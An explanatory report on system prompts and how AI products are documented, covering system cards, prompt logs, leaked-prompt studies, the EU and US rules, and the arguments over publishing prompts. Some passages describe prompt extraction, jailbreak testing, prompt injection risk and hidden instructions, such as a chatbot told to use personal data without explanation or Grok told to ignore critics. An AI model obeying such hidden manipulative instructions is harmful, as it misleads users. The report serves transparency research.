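Suppose Grok Bot labeled each reply with the name of the model that wrote it. A user who saw "Claude Opus 5.5" would know which weights produced the reply, but not which instructions, tools, filters or settings SpaceX had added, even though these also affect the user's experience.

In the expression `reply = F(M(W, I, C, T, S))`, the model is W and the system is everything to the right of the equals sign. Two systems can share one model, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. ChatGPT uses more than one model when its safety router sends a message to a different one. Most public records of AI products describe either the model alone or the system as it was on one date.

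| Record | What it describes | What can change without a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier, such as claude-fable-5-2 | Usually one set of weights, though some names, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, move to newer weights | The whole product layer |
| Model card | A trained model, its intended uses and its test results | Prompts, tools, routing and default settings |
| System card | A model and some of the safeguards around it, mostly as tested before release | Anything the company edits later, unless it revises the card |
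| App release notes | Changes the company chose to announce | Changes it left out, such as Claude Code's length limits |
| Prompt log | Dated instructions for one model in one product | Tools, filters, routing, and prompts in other products |

Willison found two prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's prompt log, dated 15 October 2025 and 18 January 2026. The model's name is the same for both, so the log records a change that the name doesn't show. But the log covers only Claude's consumer apps, so it wouldn't help someone investigating Claude Code.

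### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. At the time, people often learned about a model's faults only after it was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A model card was supposed to report how well the model worked for different groups of people, so that buyers and developers would know about such faults beforehand.

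The proposed card lists the developer, date, version, model type, intended uses, test data and results. The version entry explains how the model differs from earlier ones so that people can match a known bug to the right version, which works well when the bug is in the weights.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photos and one for a model that scores comments for toxicity. Both models take an input and return a score, with no system prompt, search tool or earlier conversation. The paper's list of suggested entries includes the decision threshold, the score at which software acts, which is now part of the product layer. The list has no entry for instructions or tools, although Mitchell and colleagues didn't consider it complete and expected developers to adapt it.

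Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and cover safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages. But Neumann and colleagues note in *Prompt Governance?* that model and system cards usually don't report system prompts.

### Prompts, tools and safeguards in two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, covers two products with identical weights. Anthropic ran its standard harmlessness tests through the API with no system prompt, then in the Claude app with a "near-final" version of its planned launch prompt. The tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, such as real-time monitoring of the model.

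| Test | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, app | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% | 86% | 99% |

In the app, the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled badly fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the system prompt. The prompt also reversed a ranking, because Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 through the API but better in the app. (Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.)

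If Anthropic later shortened those safety instructions, the app's results could move toward the API's while the weights, the name and the card stayed the same. Another release carries the same risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that the model had become worse at conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed to improve on some aspects of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both problems by updating the Claude app's system prompt, and planned to address them in training for future models. Until then, part of the protection depended on text the company could edit at any time.

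Other tests in the September card were run with safeguards on. To test Fable 5.1's defenses against hacking requests, Anthropic let an automated attacker call the protected model up to 400 times and learn from each refusal. The card therefore contains results for several systems, and a reader has to check which system produced a given number.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, reports a similar mixture of test setups. OpenAI turned off system-level safeguards when it tested difficult harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. For users under 18, it tested the model with that age group's protections in place. Another set of tests used chats with connected plugins, where the model could take actions as well as write.

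Testing a model without its filters is useful because it shows how the model would behave if a filter failed. But the results don't show what ChatGPT's users will receive, and OpenAI says its production classifiers make jailbreaks much harder.

The card's scores for older models may also come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch, so they can differ from the scores it published then. A reader who compares two cards could mistake that difference for an error or for random variation.

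Companies can keep cards up to date. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers and browsers.

Anthropic revised its June card two days after publication, when it replaced Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development with a visible switch to an Opus model. The changelog mentions the earlier version, but the main text now describes the new safeguard. Readers can still find the original wording in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic announced its July and August classifier changes in separate posts, so anyone who wants to know how Fable 5's safeguards worked on a given day has to combine several sources.

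### Why edits go unrecorded

Companies release prompts separately from models. A new model gets a launch date, a name and usually a model card, but a company can edit a prompt without creating a new identifier. Claude Opus 5, for example, had three published prompts in less than four months under the same name.

There may also be no single text to record, because software assembles the model's input separately for each request. A saved prompt template doesn't show what the model received for a particular reply, just as xAI's public prompt file didn't show what Grok received on 8 July 2025.

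In an A/B test, a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results, so a release note about "the app" can't be accurate for everyone unless it describes each version. Experiments can also confuse the company itself, as they did when Anthropic's staff missed Claude Code's reasoning bug.

Several teams or companies may also edit different parts of a system. If a developer builds an app on Claude and runs it through a cloud host, then Anthropic, the host and the developer can each change something that affects the app's replies. Even if each keeps an accurate log of its own changes, no one may have a complete record.

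Finally, many edits look too small to record. Claude Code's 25-word limit, for example, was one line in a long prompt. Announcing every edit would make the important ones hard to find, so companies have to decide in advance which ones matter, and they can easily get this wrong.

### Twenty-four configurations under one name

A few ordinary options produce many versions of a product. Suppose an app uses one model with:

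- three system prompts: a standard one, one for teenagers and an experimental one that asks for shorter answers
- two tool sets, with and without web search
- two filter settings, standard and strict
- two default levels of reasoning effort, medium and high

If every combination is possible, the number of configurations is:

`3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24`

All 24 combinations have the same model name. If a router can also choose between two models, there are 48. A record of the prompt alone would narrow the original 24 to eight, and a record of the prompt and tools would narrow them to four. In a real product, some combinations might never occur, but the date, memory and user settings would add many small variations.

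A tester who starts with the standard version and tries each alternative separately tests six of the 24 configurations. That would be enough only if the parts didn't interact.

An average can also hide a fault in one combination. If users are spread evenly across the 24 configurations and a fault lowers the success rate in one of them from 70% to 46%, the overall rate falls by only one point, to 69%. The affected users would have an obviously worse product, while other users would see no change. By the formula used earlier for Claude Code, a tester using separate sets of tasks would need about 33,000 tasks for each version of the product to detect a one-point drop reliably.

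### What 407 system prompts contain

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied system prompts, which model records usually omit. They merged four public collections into a set of 407 files from 62 companies, or 370 after allowing for near-duplicates. Anthropic had published 31 of the files. The other 376 were leaks or reconstructions, many from people who had extracted the instructions from a product.

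A simple program sorted the text into categories by looking for words typical of each one. About 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures, such as how to call a search engine or edit a file. Formatting and style accounted for 12%, memory and context for 7%, and safety policy for 5%. Among lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT", 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 concerned harmful content.

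The researchers conclude that leaked prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of a company's values, though they acknowledge that a single sentence can settle an important policy question. A company could easily regard most of this text as engineering detail and leave changes to it out of version records. Claude Code's harmful length limits were also text of this kind.

The study also helps explain why edits have unexpected effects. The program found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files. These instructions don't necessarily conflict, since they may apply to different situations, but editing one could change how a model balances the two. Prompts also contain details that go out of date. A 34,900-word prompt for Claude Cowork contained 753 mentions of 15 different model identifiers. Someone may have to edit such a prompt whenever the company releases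 or retires a model.

The category figures are rough. In a check of 48 passages, the program chose the right category for 35, or 73%, and it was right for only four of the six it had labeled as tools and procedures. Errors at this rate could change the 58% figure considerably, but they are unlikely to make safety policy the larger category.

The leaked files are a more serious weakness because the researchers couldn't verify when most of them were in use or whether they were complete, and 341 of the 407 appeared in only one of the four collections. A chatbot can also make up instructions, as Grok's answers about its own prompt showed.

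Patsakis and colleagues used Anthropic's published prompts for a partial check, comparing the official prompt with a leaked one for each of five Claude models. The official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Measured by matching five-word sequences, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the official text for four of the models, but only 38% for Sonnet 4.6.

The high matches are good evidence that those leaks contain genuine text, but they can't confirm the roughly 17,000 additional words, which are mostly about tools. If those words are also genuine, even someone who follows every official prompt edit sees only a small part of the instructions.

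Official and leaked records of Claude's prompts differ greatly in how much text changes from one prompt to the next. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between consecutive official prompts for its Sonnet models and 1,424 for its Opus models. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was 15,049. The leaks may include tool descriptions that Anthropic rewrites often, or one leak may have captured more of the prompt than the next. The researchers consider the leaked series evidence that the records are unstable, not evidence of what changed in the product.

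These series also go from one model to the next, so they don't show how much text companies change while a model's name stays the same. The three prompts for Opus 5 are better evidence of that, but they cover only one model in one product.

### Rules for text that is easy to edit

Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can inspect. Neumann and colleagues found eight policy documents that discuss system prompts and examined the American and European approaches in detail.

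A US executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors can disclose their system prompts as evidence of neutrality. Guidance issued that December recognizes that several companies may add instructions to one product, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to test what those instructions do. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators of the most advanced models are supposed to receive the system prompt, but the code doesn't require prompt versions, change logs or a new evaluation after an edit.

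Neumann and colleagues argue that these approaches assume officials can infer a company's intentions from a prompt and predict the model's behavior from it. Neither assumption holds reliably. The prompt may also be only one of several layers that affect behavior, and the company can replace it the day after an official reads it. They warn of a "false sense of control", in which a regulator approves a well-written prompt and believes it has dealt with the behavior. Because prompts are easy to change, companies and governments may also use them for problems that need better training or testing.

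This is a convincing argument against relying on disclosure alone, but a weaker one against disclosure itself, because a prompt can be good evidence of what a company tried to do. For example, the line that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump was informative even though Grok didn't follow it consistently. Neumann and colleagues also treat disclosure as a starting point and want regulators to combine it with tests of behavior and a history of changes.

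Laws that attach duties to models can also leave out prompt edits. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report, which can be a system card, when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but it doesn't define "substantially modified". A prompt edit involves no training, so it probably wouldn't require a new report on its own. This may vary between companies, because each large developer has to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Removing a major safeguard could also require disclosure if it materially changes the developer's framework, because the developer must then publish the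 new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Evaluations, incidents and replication

An evaluation result applies to the configuration that produced it. A hospital comparing how Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 handle harmful requests would rank them one way using the API scores and the opposite way using the app scores. If the hospital then wrote its own system prompt, neither set of scores would apply to its product. It would have to rerun the test with that prompt and the tools its staff would use, and again after significant edits.

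Incident reports can go wrong for the same reason. For example, Claude Opus 5 might tell a parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine from memory on 29 October 2026. An investigator who asked the same question a week later would be testing the 30 October prompt, which has a new section on medicines. If the report named only "Claude Opus 5", the investigator might conclude that the parent had misremembered. With the exact date, the investigator could find the prompt edit, because Anthropic publishes dated prompts for its apps. For a product without a public log, the date would help only if the company had kept its own records.

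SB 53 requires a system for reporting critical safety incidents, which include only very serious events. AGORA's copy of the law lists four things the system must collect: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The list doesn't include the model's version, prompt, tools or filters. A company can include these in its description, but a member of the public who files a report usually won't know them.

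Companies also tend to fix faults quickly, which can remove the conditions that caused them. xAI could recreate the faulty input behind Grok's posts of July 2025, but outside researchers couldn't.

A scientist who repeats a study of ChatGPT and gets a different result may not be able to tell why. The original result may have been a fluke, or OpenAI may have changed the weights or the product layer since then. Several papers reviewed by Neumann and colleagues warn that frequent prompt edits make it hard to reconstruct which version was active when. Recording the date narrows the possibilities, but two researchers who test on the same afternoon may still be in different A/B test groups.

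Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can save the weights, chat template, prompt and settings, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later. But the experiment doesn't show what people received from a company's app. For a study of the app, later researchers may have only the saved questions and replies. They can check how the original team graded those replies, but not whether the same product would have given them again.

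## Which system prompts are published, and how complete are they?

People can look up the instructions a chatbot had on a given day only if the company publishes its system prompts and keeps the old ones available. As of late 2026, Anthropic is the only large AI company that regularly does this for a chatbot, and it leaves out much of the text.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks nine companies, not including Microsoft. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index lists two of the companies, Anthropic and xAI, as publishing system prompts. For the other seven, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, it reports "no transparency on system prompts for the deployed models". The summer 2025 edition also listed only Anthropic and xAI as publishing theirs.

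| Company | What is public, and for which products | Past versions | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One core prompt per current model, for the Claude web, desktop and phone apps | Yes, with dates | Prompts for chats with web search on, tool descriptions, Claude Code, Cowork |
| xAI | Prompt templates for Grok in its app, on X and in the API; the code of its coding agent | Yes, but the last update to the templates was in late 2025 | Newer prompts, and text that other software adds |
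| OpenAI | Instructions for the coding agent Codex; the Model Spec | Yes | ChatGPT's prompt and the hidden API prompt |
| Google | No prompt for Gemini | None | The whole prompt |
| Meta | No prompt for its own AI service | None | The whole prompt |
| Microsoft | No official Copilot prompt, only leaks | None | The whole prompt |
| DeepSeek | Model weights, but no prompt for its app | None | The whole prompt |

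The institute defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts in use, keeping their history and explaining the main design decisions. Its panel of seven experts gives each company one grade for information sharing as a whole, which has ten indicators, and no separate grade for prompt transparency. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B− without publishing a chatbot prompt, while xAI got a D despite its public templates, so these grades are a poor guide to prompt disclosure.

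### Anthropic's prompt log

Anthropic shared the prompt for Claude 3 once, in March 2024, and has published its app prompts regularly since August 2024. By June 2026, the institute had counted 25 prompts for 13 models. The count seems to include each model's first prompt, so the other 12 would be revised prompts for models that kept the same name.

One of these edits, on 19 November 2025, told Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that they needn't apologize to people who were unnecessarily rude. Willison's collection of notes, *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, includes this edit.

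The log may have lost an entry. The institute counted three prompts for Haiku 4.5, which is consistent with the original from October 2025 and edits in November 2025 and January 2026. In September 2026, after Anthropic moved each model's prompts to a separate page, Willison described only the October and January versions. He may have left out the November version, or it may have disappeared in the move.

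Anthropic also publishes only the core prompt for some chats with web search off. Copes reports in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* that the Opus 5 core prompt has 3,227 words. AI World puts the full prompt for Fable 5 at about 25,000 words, or 70 pages. These are different models, and the larger figure presumably comes from a leak, but Patsakis and colleagues found a similar ratio between official and leaked Claude prompts.

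Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, but outsiders can sometimes get Claude Code's. Willison did so in October 2025 by intercepting the prompt.

The log doesn't apply to the API either, but this gap may be smaller. Chan (2026) presumes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that Anthropic adds no system prompt there. This is consistent with Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, which compare the app with "the API without a system prompt".

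### What one comparison can show

A diff is a list of the differences between two versions of a text. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, used one to compare the prompts from 5 February and 16 April 2026. Most of what he found falls into a few groups:

- **Safety rules.** After refusing a request for reasons of child safety, Claude must treat every later request in the conversation with "extreme caution". If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers for diet or exercise anywhere in the conversation.
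- **Contested questions.** Claude may decline to give a one-word answer about a disputed issue or person and explain why. Willison connects this to screenshots in which people force a chatbot to answer yes or no.
- **Working style.** If a request leaves out minor details, Claude should make a reasonable attempt before asking questions. It should also keep its answers short and not urge people to stay when they want to end the chat.
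- **Tools.** Before saying that it has no access to something, such as the user's calendar, Claude should search for a tool that provides it.

Some of these changes could explain differences that users notice. Suppose someone tells Claude they have been skipping meals and later asks how many calories to eat. Claude might have given a number under the older prompt, because that prompt didn't mention disordered eating by name, but it should avoid giving any under the newer one.

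The diff can't show that the prompt caused such a change, because Opus 4.7 also had new weights. Someone would have to run each model with each prompt, four combinations in all, to separate the two effects.

Anthropic doesn't give a reason for each edit, so readers have to guess. The new prompt dropped a line telling Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused them. But the line was back in the prompt for Fable 5.1 in September. The overuse may have returned with a different model, or Anthropic may have removed the line too early.

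Comparing incomplete prompts can also wrongly suggest that Anthropic removed a feature. The published prompt for Fable 5 explained when Claude could use a tool to end an abusive conversation, and the prompt for Fable 5.1 didn't mention the tool. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1, it described detailed rules for using the tool. It said they came from a separate block of instructions, and that the app attaches such blocks depending on which features are on. This is only a chatbot's account, but it fits Anthropic's statement about the core prompt.

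The published prompts also leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In April, Willison asked Opus 4.7 to list its tools, and it named 23, including ones for weather, recipes, maps and past chats. If Anthropic rewrote the search tool's description so that Claude searched less often, the published prompt could stay the same.

### xAI's templates

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" posts of May 2025. Its collection on GitHub includes prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to API requests. GitHub keeps a history of edits, which is how outsiders could read the lines xAI added that July to stop Grok from adopting Musk's opinions.

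The files are templates written in Jinja, a language for text with blanks and conditions. A condition can include a paragraph for some requests and not others, and a blank can hold anything from the date to another page of instructions. For example, a template with five optional paragraphs can produce 32 different prompts before the software fills in any blanks. A reader of the template sees all five paragraphs but doesn't know which ones the software included for a particular request. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 is simpler, with a single blank for the date and time.

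Software can also add text outside the template, as xAI's code update did on 8 July 2025. One of the lines xAI later blamed did not appear even in the public history.

The gap misled people who had read the public files carefully. Willison first guessed that the published line on "politically incorrect" claims was the cause, then added a correction when xAI released its own account on 12 July.

xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever a new one went live. That would shorten delays and prevent some omissions. It might not have revealed the July fault, though, because the code update could add the old text without any edit to the template.

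The templates are now out of date. xAI last updated the templates on 18 November 2025, according to GitHub's list of its public projects, although it updated other projects as late as 10 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives December 2025 as the last update but still describes the releases as regular. Either date leaves a gap of more than eight months. xAI edited Grok's prompts several times in July 2025 alone, so they are very unlikely to have stayed the same for that long.

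Some products are missing altogether. The templates can't include instructions for Grok Bot, which launched in August 2026. Grok's characters, such as a therapist and an anime girl called Ani, are also missing from the institute's list of what xAI has published. 404 Media found these characters' prompts exposed on Grok's website.

xAI has released more of its coding agent, Grok Build. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that the company published all of the agent's code in July 2026. This followed complaints that the agent could upload a user's entire folder, which in one case included passwords and private documents. The code presumably includes the agent's instructions, but those wouldn't tell anyone what the chatbot on X receives.

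### OpenAI's public and hidden instructions

OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex. In April 2026, the instructions for GPT-5.5 included the order "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant. OpenAI was presumably correcting a habit of the model.

The public code also contains text that Codex adds during a task. When a user sets a goal, the software injects a prompt at the end of a turn to keep the agent working until it reaches the goal or uses up its token budget. Outsiders can therefore read at least some of Codex's injected reminders in full, whereas Anthropic's published prompts give only the names of the reminders in its apps.

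OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's system prompt. When it introduced study mode in July 2025, it said the feature ran on "custom system instructions" written with teachers, and it described the aims of those instructions but did not publish the text. Willison asked ChatGPT for the text in several ways and got the same result each time, which is fairly good evidence that it was real. The instructions, which made an existing chatbot look like a new product, told ChatGPT to find out what the student already knew, guide them with questions and not do their homework.

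GPT-5's hidden API prompt may also set a default length for answers. In a version that a user extracted in August 2025, the default was 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and developers could override it. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but he also got an answer of about 3 from GPT-5. If that is correct, OpenAI could make answers longer for many developers by changing this hidden default.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of about 28,000 words that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It had six dated versions by December 2025. The Spec isn't the text that ChatGPT receives, so someone who read it in April 2025 would not have learned that ChatGPT's prompt had a line on adapting to the user's tone.

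The institute's entry for OpenAI is therefore too broad, since Codex is also a deployed product. The same is true of its entry for the French company Mistral, which published the prompts for its coding agent, Vibe, in December 2025. Both companies publish instructions for a coding agent but not for their chatbot, while Anthropic does the reverse.

### Companies that publish nothing for their chatbots

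Google has published neither Gemini's system prompt nor a detailed description of how it wants the model to behave. Meta hasn't published either one for its own models, but it has promised a specification of how its most advanced models should behave, including when they should refuse requests.

DeepSeek's published model weights don't include the system prompt used in its app, and anyone who runs the model can write a different one. In 2025 the institute made the same point about Meta's open-weight models.

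For Microsoft, the evidence comes from users. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot, now called Copilot, to reveal its instructions, which included keeping its internal name, "Sydney", secret. Willison also recovered the prompt for Spark, an app builder from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note that online communities try to extract prompts in this way. These communities' collections can fill gaps, but they seldom show when a company began or stopped using a prompt.

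### What the European code asks for

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should describe in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate, including by "providing the system prompt". The report goes to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, and the public doesn't automatically receive the prompt. The requirement applies only to models that could pose systemic risks, in practice the most powerful ones.

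Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains this requirement. Meta declined to sign, and DeepSeek has taken no public position. OpenAI and Google may therefore have to give the AI Office prompts they have never published.

The code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, although one model may run with many. Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that a company should submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model. Grok 4's published chat prompt, for example, included an instruction to take a non-partisan view when someone demanded a one-sided answer to a political question, but its API prompt didn't. An official who saw only one would get the wrong idea about the other product.

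A company could object that the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes the chapter as relevant only to providers of models and "not AI systems". Chan points out that companies following the code are also supposed to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it fits the purpose of the report better, since the AI Office could hardly judge a company's safeguards without knowing which products have them. Chan doesn't think the code covers prompts written by other developers, whose products the model's provider can't foresee.

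Chan also infers that submitted prompts must match the ones in use. But without a duty to keep change logs, it is unclear how soon a company would have to report an edit. Chan suggests that the AI Office could ask companies whether their submissions are current and compare the submissions with leaked prompts. Asking depends on the company's honesty, and comparing depends on the quality of the leak. Chan also suggests that the office could request documents on how companies prevent unauthorized edits.

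Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What American agencies can request

Vendors can also disclose system prompts under the July 2025 executive order on federal purchasing, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Later guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to get enough information from vendors to decide whether a language model meets the order's principles (Fox Rothschild, *New OMB memo imposes detailed new disclosure requirement on government contractors*, 2025). Vendors give this information to the agency buying the product, and the guidance doesn't create a public archive.

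Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the White House guidance, dated 11 December 2025, doesn't ban any particular model. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies should request the vendor's acceptable use rules, help for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a model, system or data card. Agencies that want more transparency can also ask about training, evaluations, controls for organizations and changes made by other companies.

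ExecutiveGov's summary doesn't mention system prompts in either list. An agency that wants the prompt should probably ask for it specifically, because a vendor could meet much of the basic request with documents already public. Agencies should not demand model weights, but a system prompt is much less sensitive, and the order treats it as possible evidence.

Many agencies buy AI through a reseller, which may not know what instructions the developer has added. OMB acknowledges this in its guidance, as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). In these cases, the information available depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

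Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (May 2026) cites the guidance as one of its bases. Lawfare criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own performance and for being too lenient with existing contracts. An agency that bought a chatbot before the guidance may therefore still be using it without having seen its system prompt.

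## Should companies publish their system prompts?

A federal agency can refuse to buy a chatbot until it has seen the system prompt. Ordinary users lack that leverage, so they see the prompt only if the company publishes it or someone leaks it. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to publish the exact text. OpenAI publishes principles but keeps ChatGPT's prompt private. Another proposal is to let independent auditors read prompts in confidence.

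### The case for publication

Users often can't tell from a reply whose interests the instructions serve. A locked-out WhatsApp customer would have been unlikely to guess that the support bot was instructed not to mention regulators. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a leaked prompt that told a chatbot to work users' personal information into its replies "without explanation". Someone who got such a reply might just have been pleased by how relevant it was.

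Publication also lets outsiders date a change. Anthropic's prompts once allowed Claude to write fiction with sexual or violent themes, within limits. Months later, a newer prompt ruled out all graphic sexual or violent creative writing. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) could describe this reversal because Anthropic had published both prompts. A novelist who ran into new refusals could check whether they began when the prompt changed, though a new model or filter might also be responsible.

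Researchers need the text of system prompts to repeat each other's work. The New York Times could replay Grok's prompts from May and July 2025 only because xAI had published them. Wang and colleagues had only unofficial copies of the apps' prompts, so they couldn't rule out the prompts as the cause of the apps' lower scores.

Finally, publishing prompts may make a company more careful about edits, because people will read them. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its Model Spec, writing that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". But publication deters only edits that would embarrass the company. xAI, for example, itself published the line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. A company that wants to hide something can also put it in unpublished text or train it into the model.

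### Copying by competitors

One objection to publishing system prompts is that a good prompt can take a lot of expert work, which competitors could then copy immediately. OpenAI, for example, wrote the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode with teachers. The objection is strongest for small companies that build on another company's model, because the prompt may be most of what they have made.

The competitive argument for keeping prompts secret is weaker for large companies. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed research in which a prompt's effects varied with the model, the subject and small changes in wording. A copied prompt may therefore work worse on a competitor's model. OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, and xAI has released the code of Grok Build, even though coding agents are a fiercely competitive business. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's prompt private,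 so companies evidently disagree about how valuable these prompts are.

Copying can also help users. If one company writes a careful passage on eating disorders, its competitors' customers benefit when they borrow it.

### Does secrecy keep attackers out?

People who know a product's exact rules can look for gaps in them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes exposed hidden text as an amplifier of other attacks. An attacker who knows the rules can write a more precise prompt injection, and one who also knows an agent's tools can see which actions to target.

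Invicti, a security company, was summarizing guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that advises software developers on security. In August, OWASP (2026) published its latest list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with "hidden context exposure" in eighth place. Hidden context includes the system prompt, developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy text. Votes by security practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents determined the rest, so the position mostly reflects expert opinion.

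An SC Media article produced with OWASP advises developers to assume that others can discover hidden context. It recommends keeping passwords and other secrets out of that context and not relying on it alone to enforce permissions or policies.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the previous list, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, an attacker who learns it may try to get around it. The bank's payment software should reject any transaction over the limit, whatever the chatbot writes. This is a better solution than hiding the number, because it then matters much less who knows the limit.

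According to the review by Neumann and colleagues, researchers have also found that system prompts are hard to keep secret. A determined attacker may therefore already have a prompt that ordinary users don't have.

This reply to the security objection is strong but incomplete. OWASP doesn't recommend publishing prompts, and in its 2025 entry it describes an application's internal decision rules as something to keep confidential. Some rules also can't be fully enforced by separate software, as payment rules can. How a chatbot should respond to a question about weapons depends partly on the model's judgment, and outside filters catch only some mistakes. Publishing such a rule could save an attacker time, although OWASP doesn't estimate how much. Anthropic has published safety instructions in its app prompts for over two years, so it presumably considers the risk acceptable.

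### Misread lines and false assurance

A single line from a system prompt can look sinister or silly out of context, like the instruction that Codex never talk about goblins. Critics can also use such a line in political attacks. Neumann and colleagues warn that governments could use their purchasing power to make providers add, weaken or remove restrictions in their prompts. If a prompt were published, officials could object to specific sentences in it.

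Keeping a system prompt secret doesn't prevent people from misreading it, because leaks produce the same fragments with less context. A company that publishes the whole prompt, with dates and reasons, can at least point to the rest when someone misreads a fragment. More text would also have helped Willison, whose first explanation of Grok's July 2025 posts was wrong.

The other worry is that published text makes people too confident. It can give regulators a false sense of control. Neumann and colleagues also describe a "compliance illusion", in which a company satisfies a disclosure rule with a well-written prompt even if its product behaves differently.

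Behavioral tests would reveal the difference. The objection is strongest when a company presents a partial text as complete, or stops updating it without saying so.

### What users want to see and change

*Who Controls the Conversation?* reports a survey of 109 users. Its researchers first collected 1,309 official, leaked and community-written prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and safety. Survey participants then read real excerpts from prompts, divided 100 points among possible benefits and risks, and chose from lists what they would want to see or control, and when.

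About 12% of respondents hadn't known that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected something like them, and 43% knew. Nearly all (98%) saw benefits, above all safety and accuracy. Most (83.5%) also saw risks, and they gave the most points to the risk that a prompt would build a biased worldview into the product.

When the researchers asked about transparency, 68% definitely wanted some form of it, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% didn't want it. Those who said it depended often mentioned medical, legal or financial advice, or wanted to investigate an unexplained refusal. Lin and colleagues cite the survey as finding that nearly 90% of users "demand" more transparency, which overstates the results.

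Participants who wanted transparency didn't always want the full prompt. It was the most popular format but accounted for only 27% of choices, followed by a summary at 23%. Participants most often wanted the information at first use (60%), after a system update (55%) and on request in the settings (55%). Many therefore wanted to hear about changes, which they couldn't learn from a prompt published once and never updated.

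Participants also took the objections seriously, with 73% considering security risks a valid concern, 57% misuse and 40% political weaponization. They were least sympathetic to companies' worries about legal liability and their brands. One participant accepted that transparency could be a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine".

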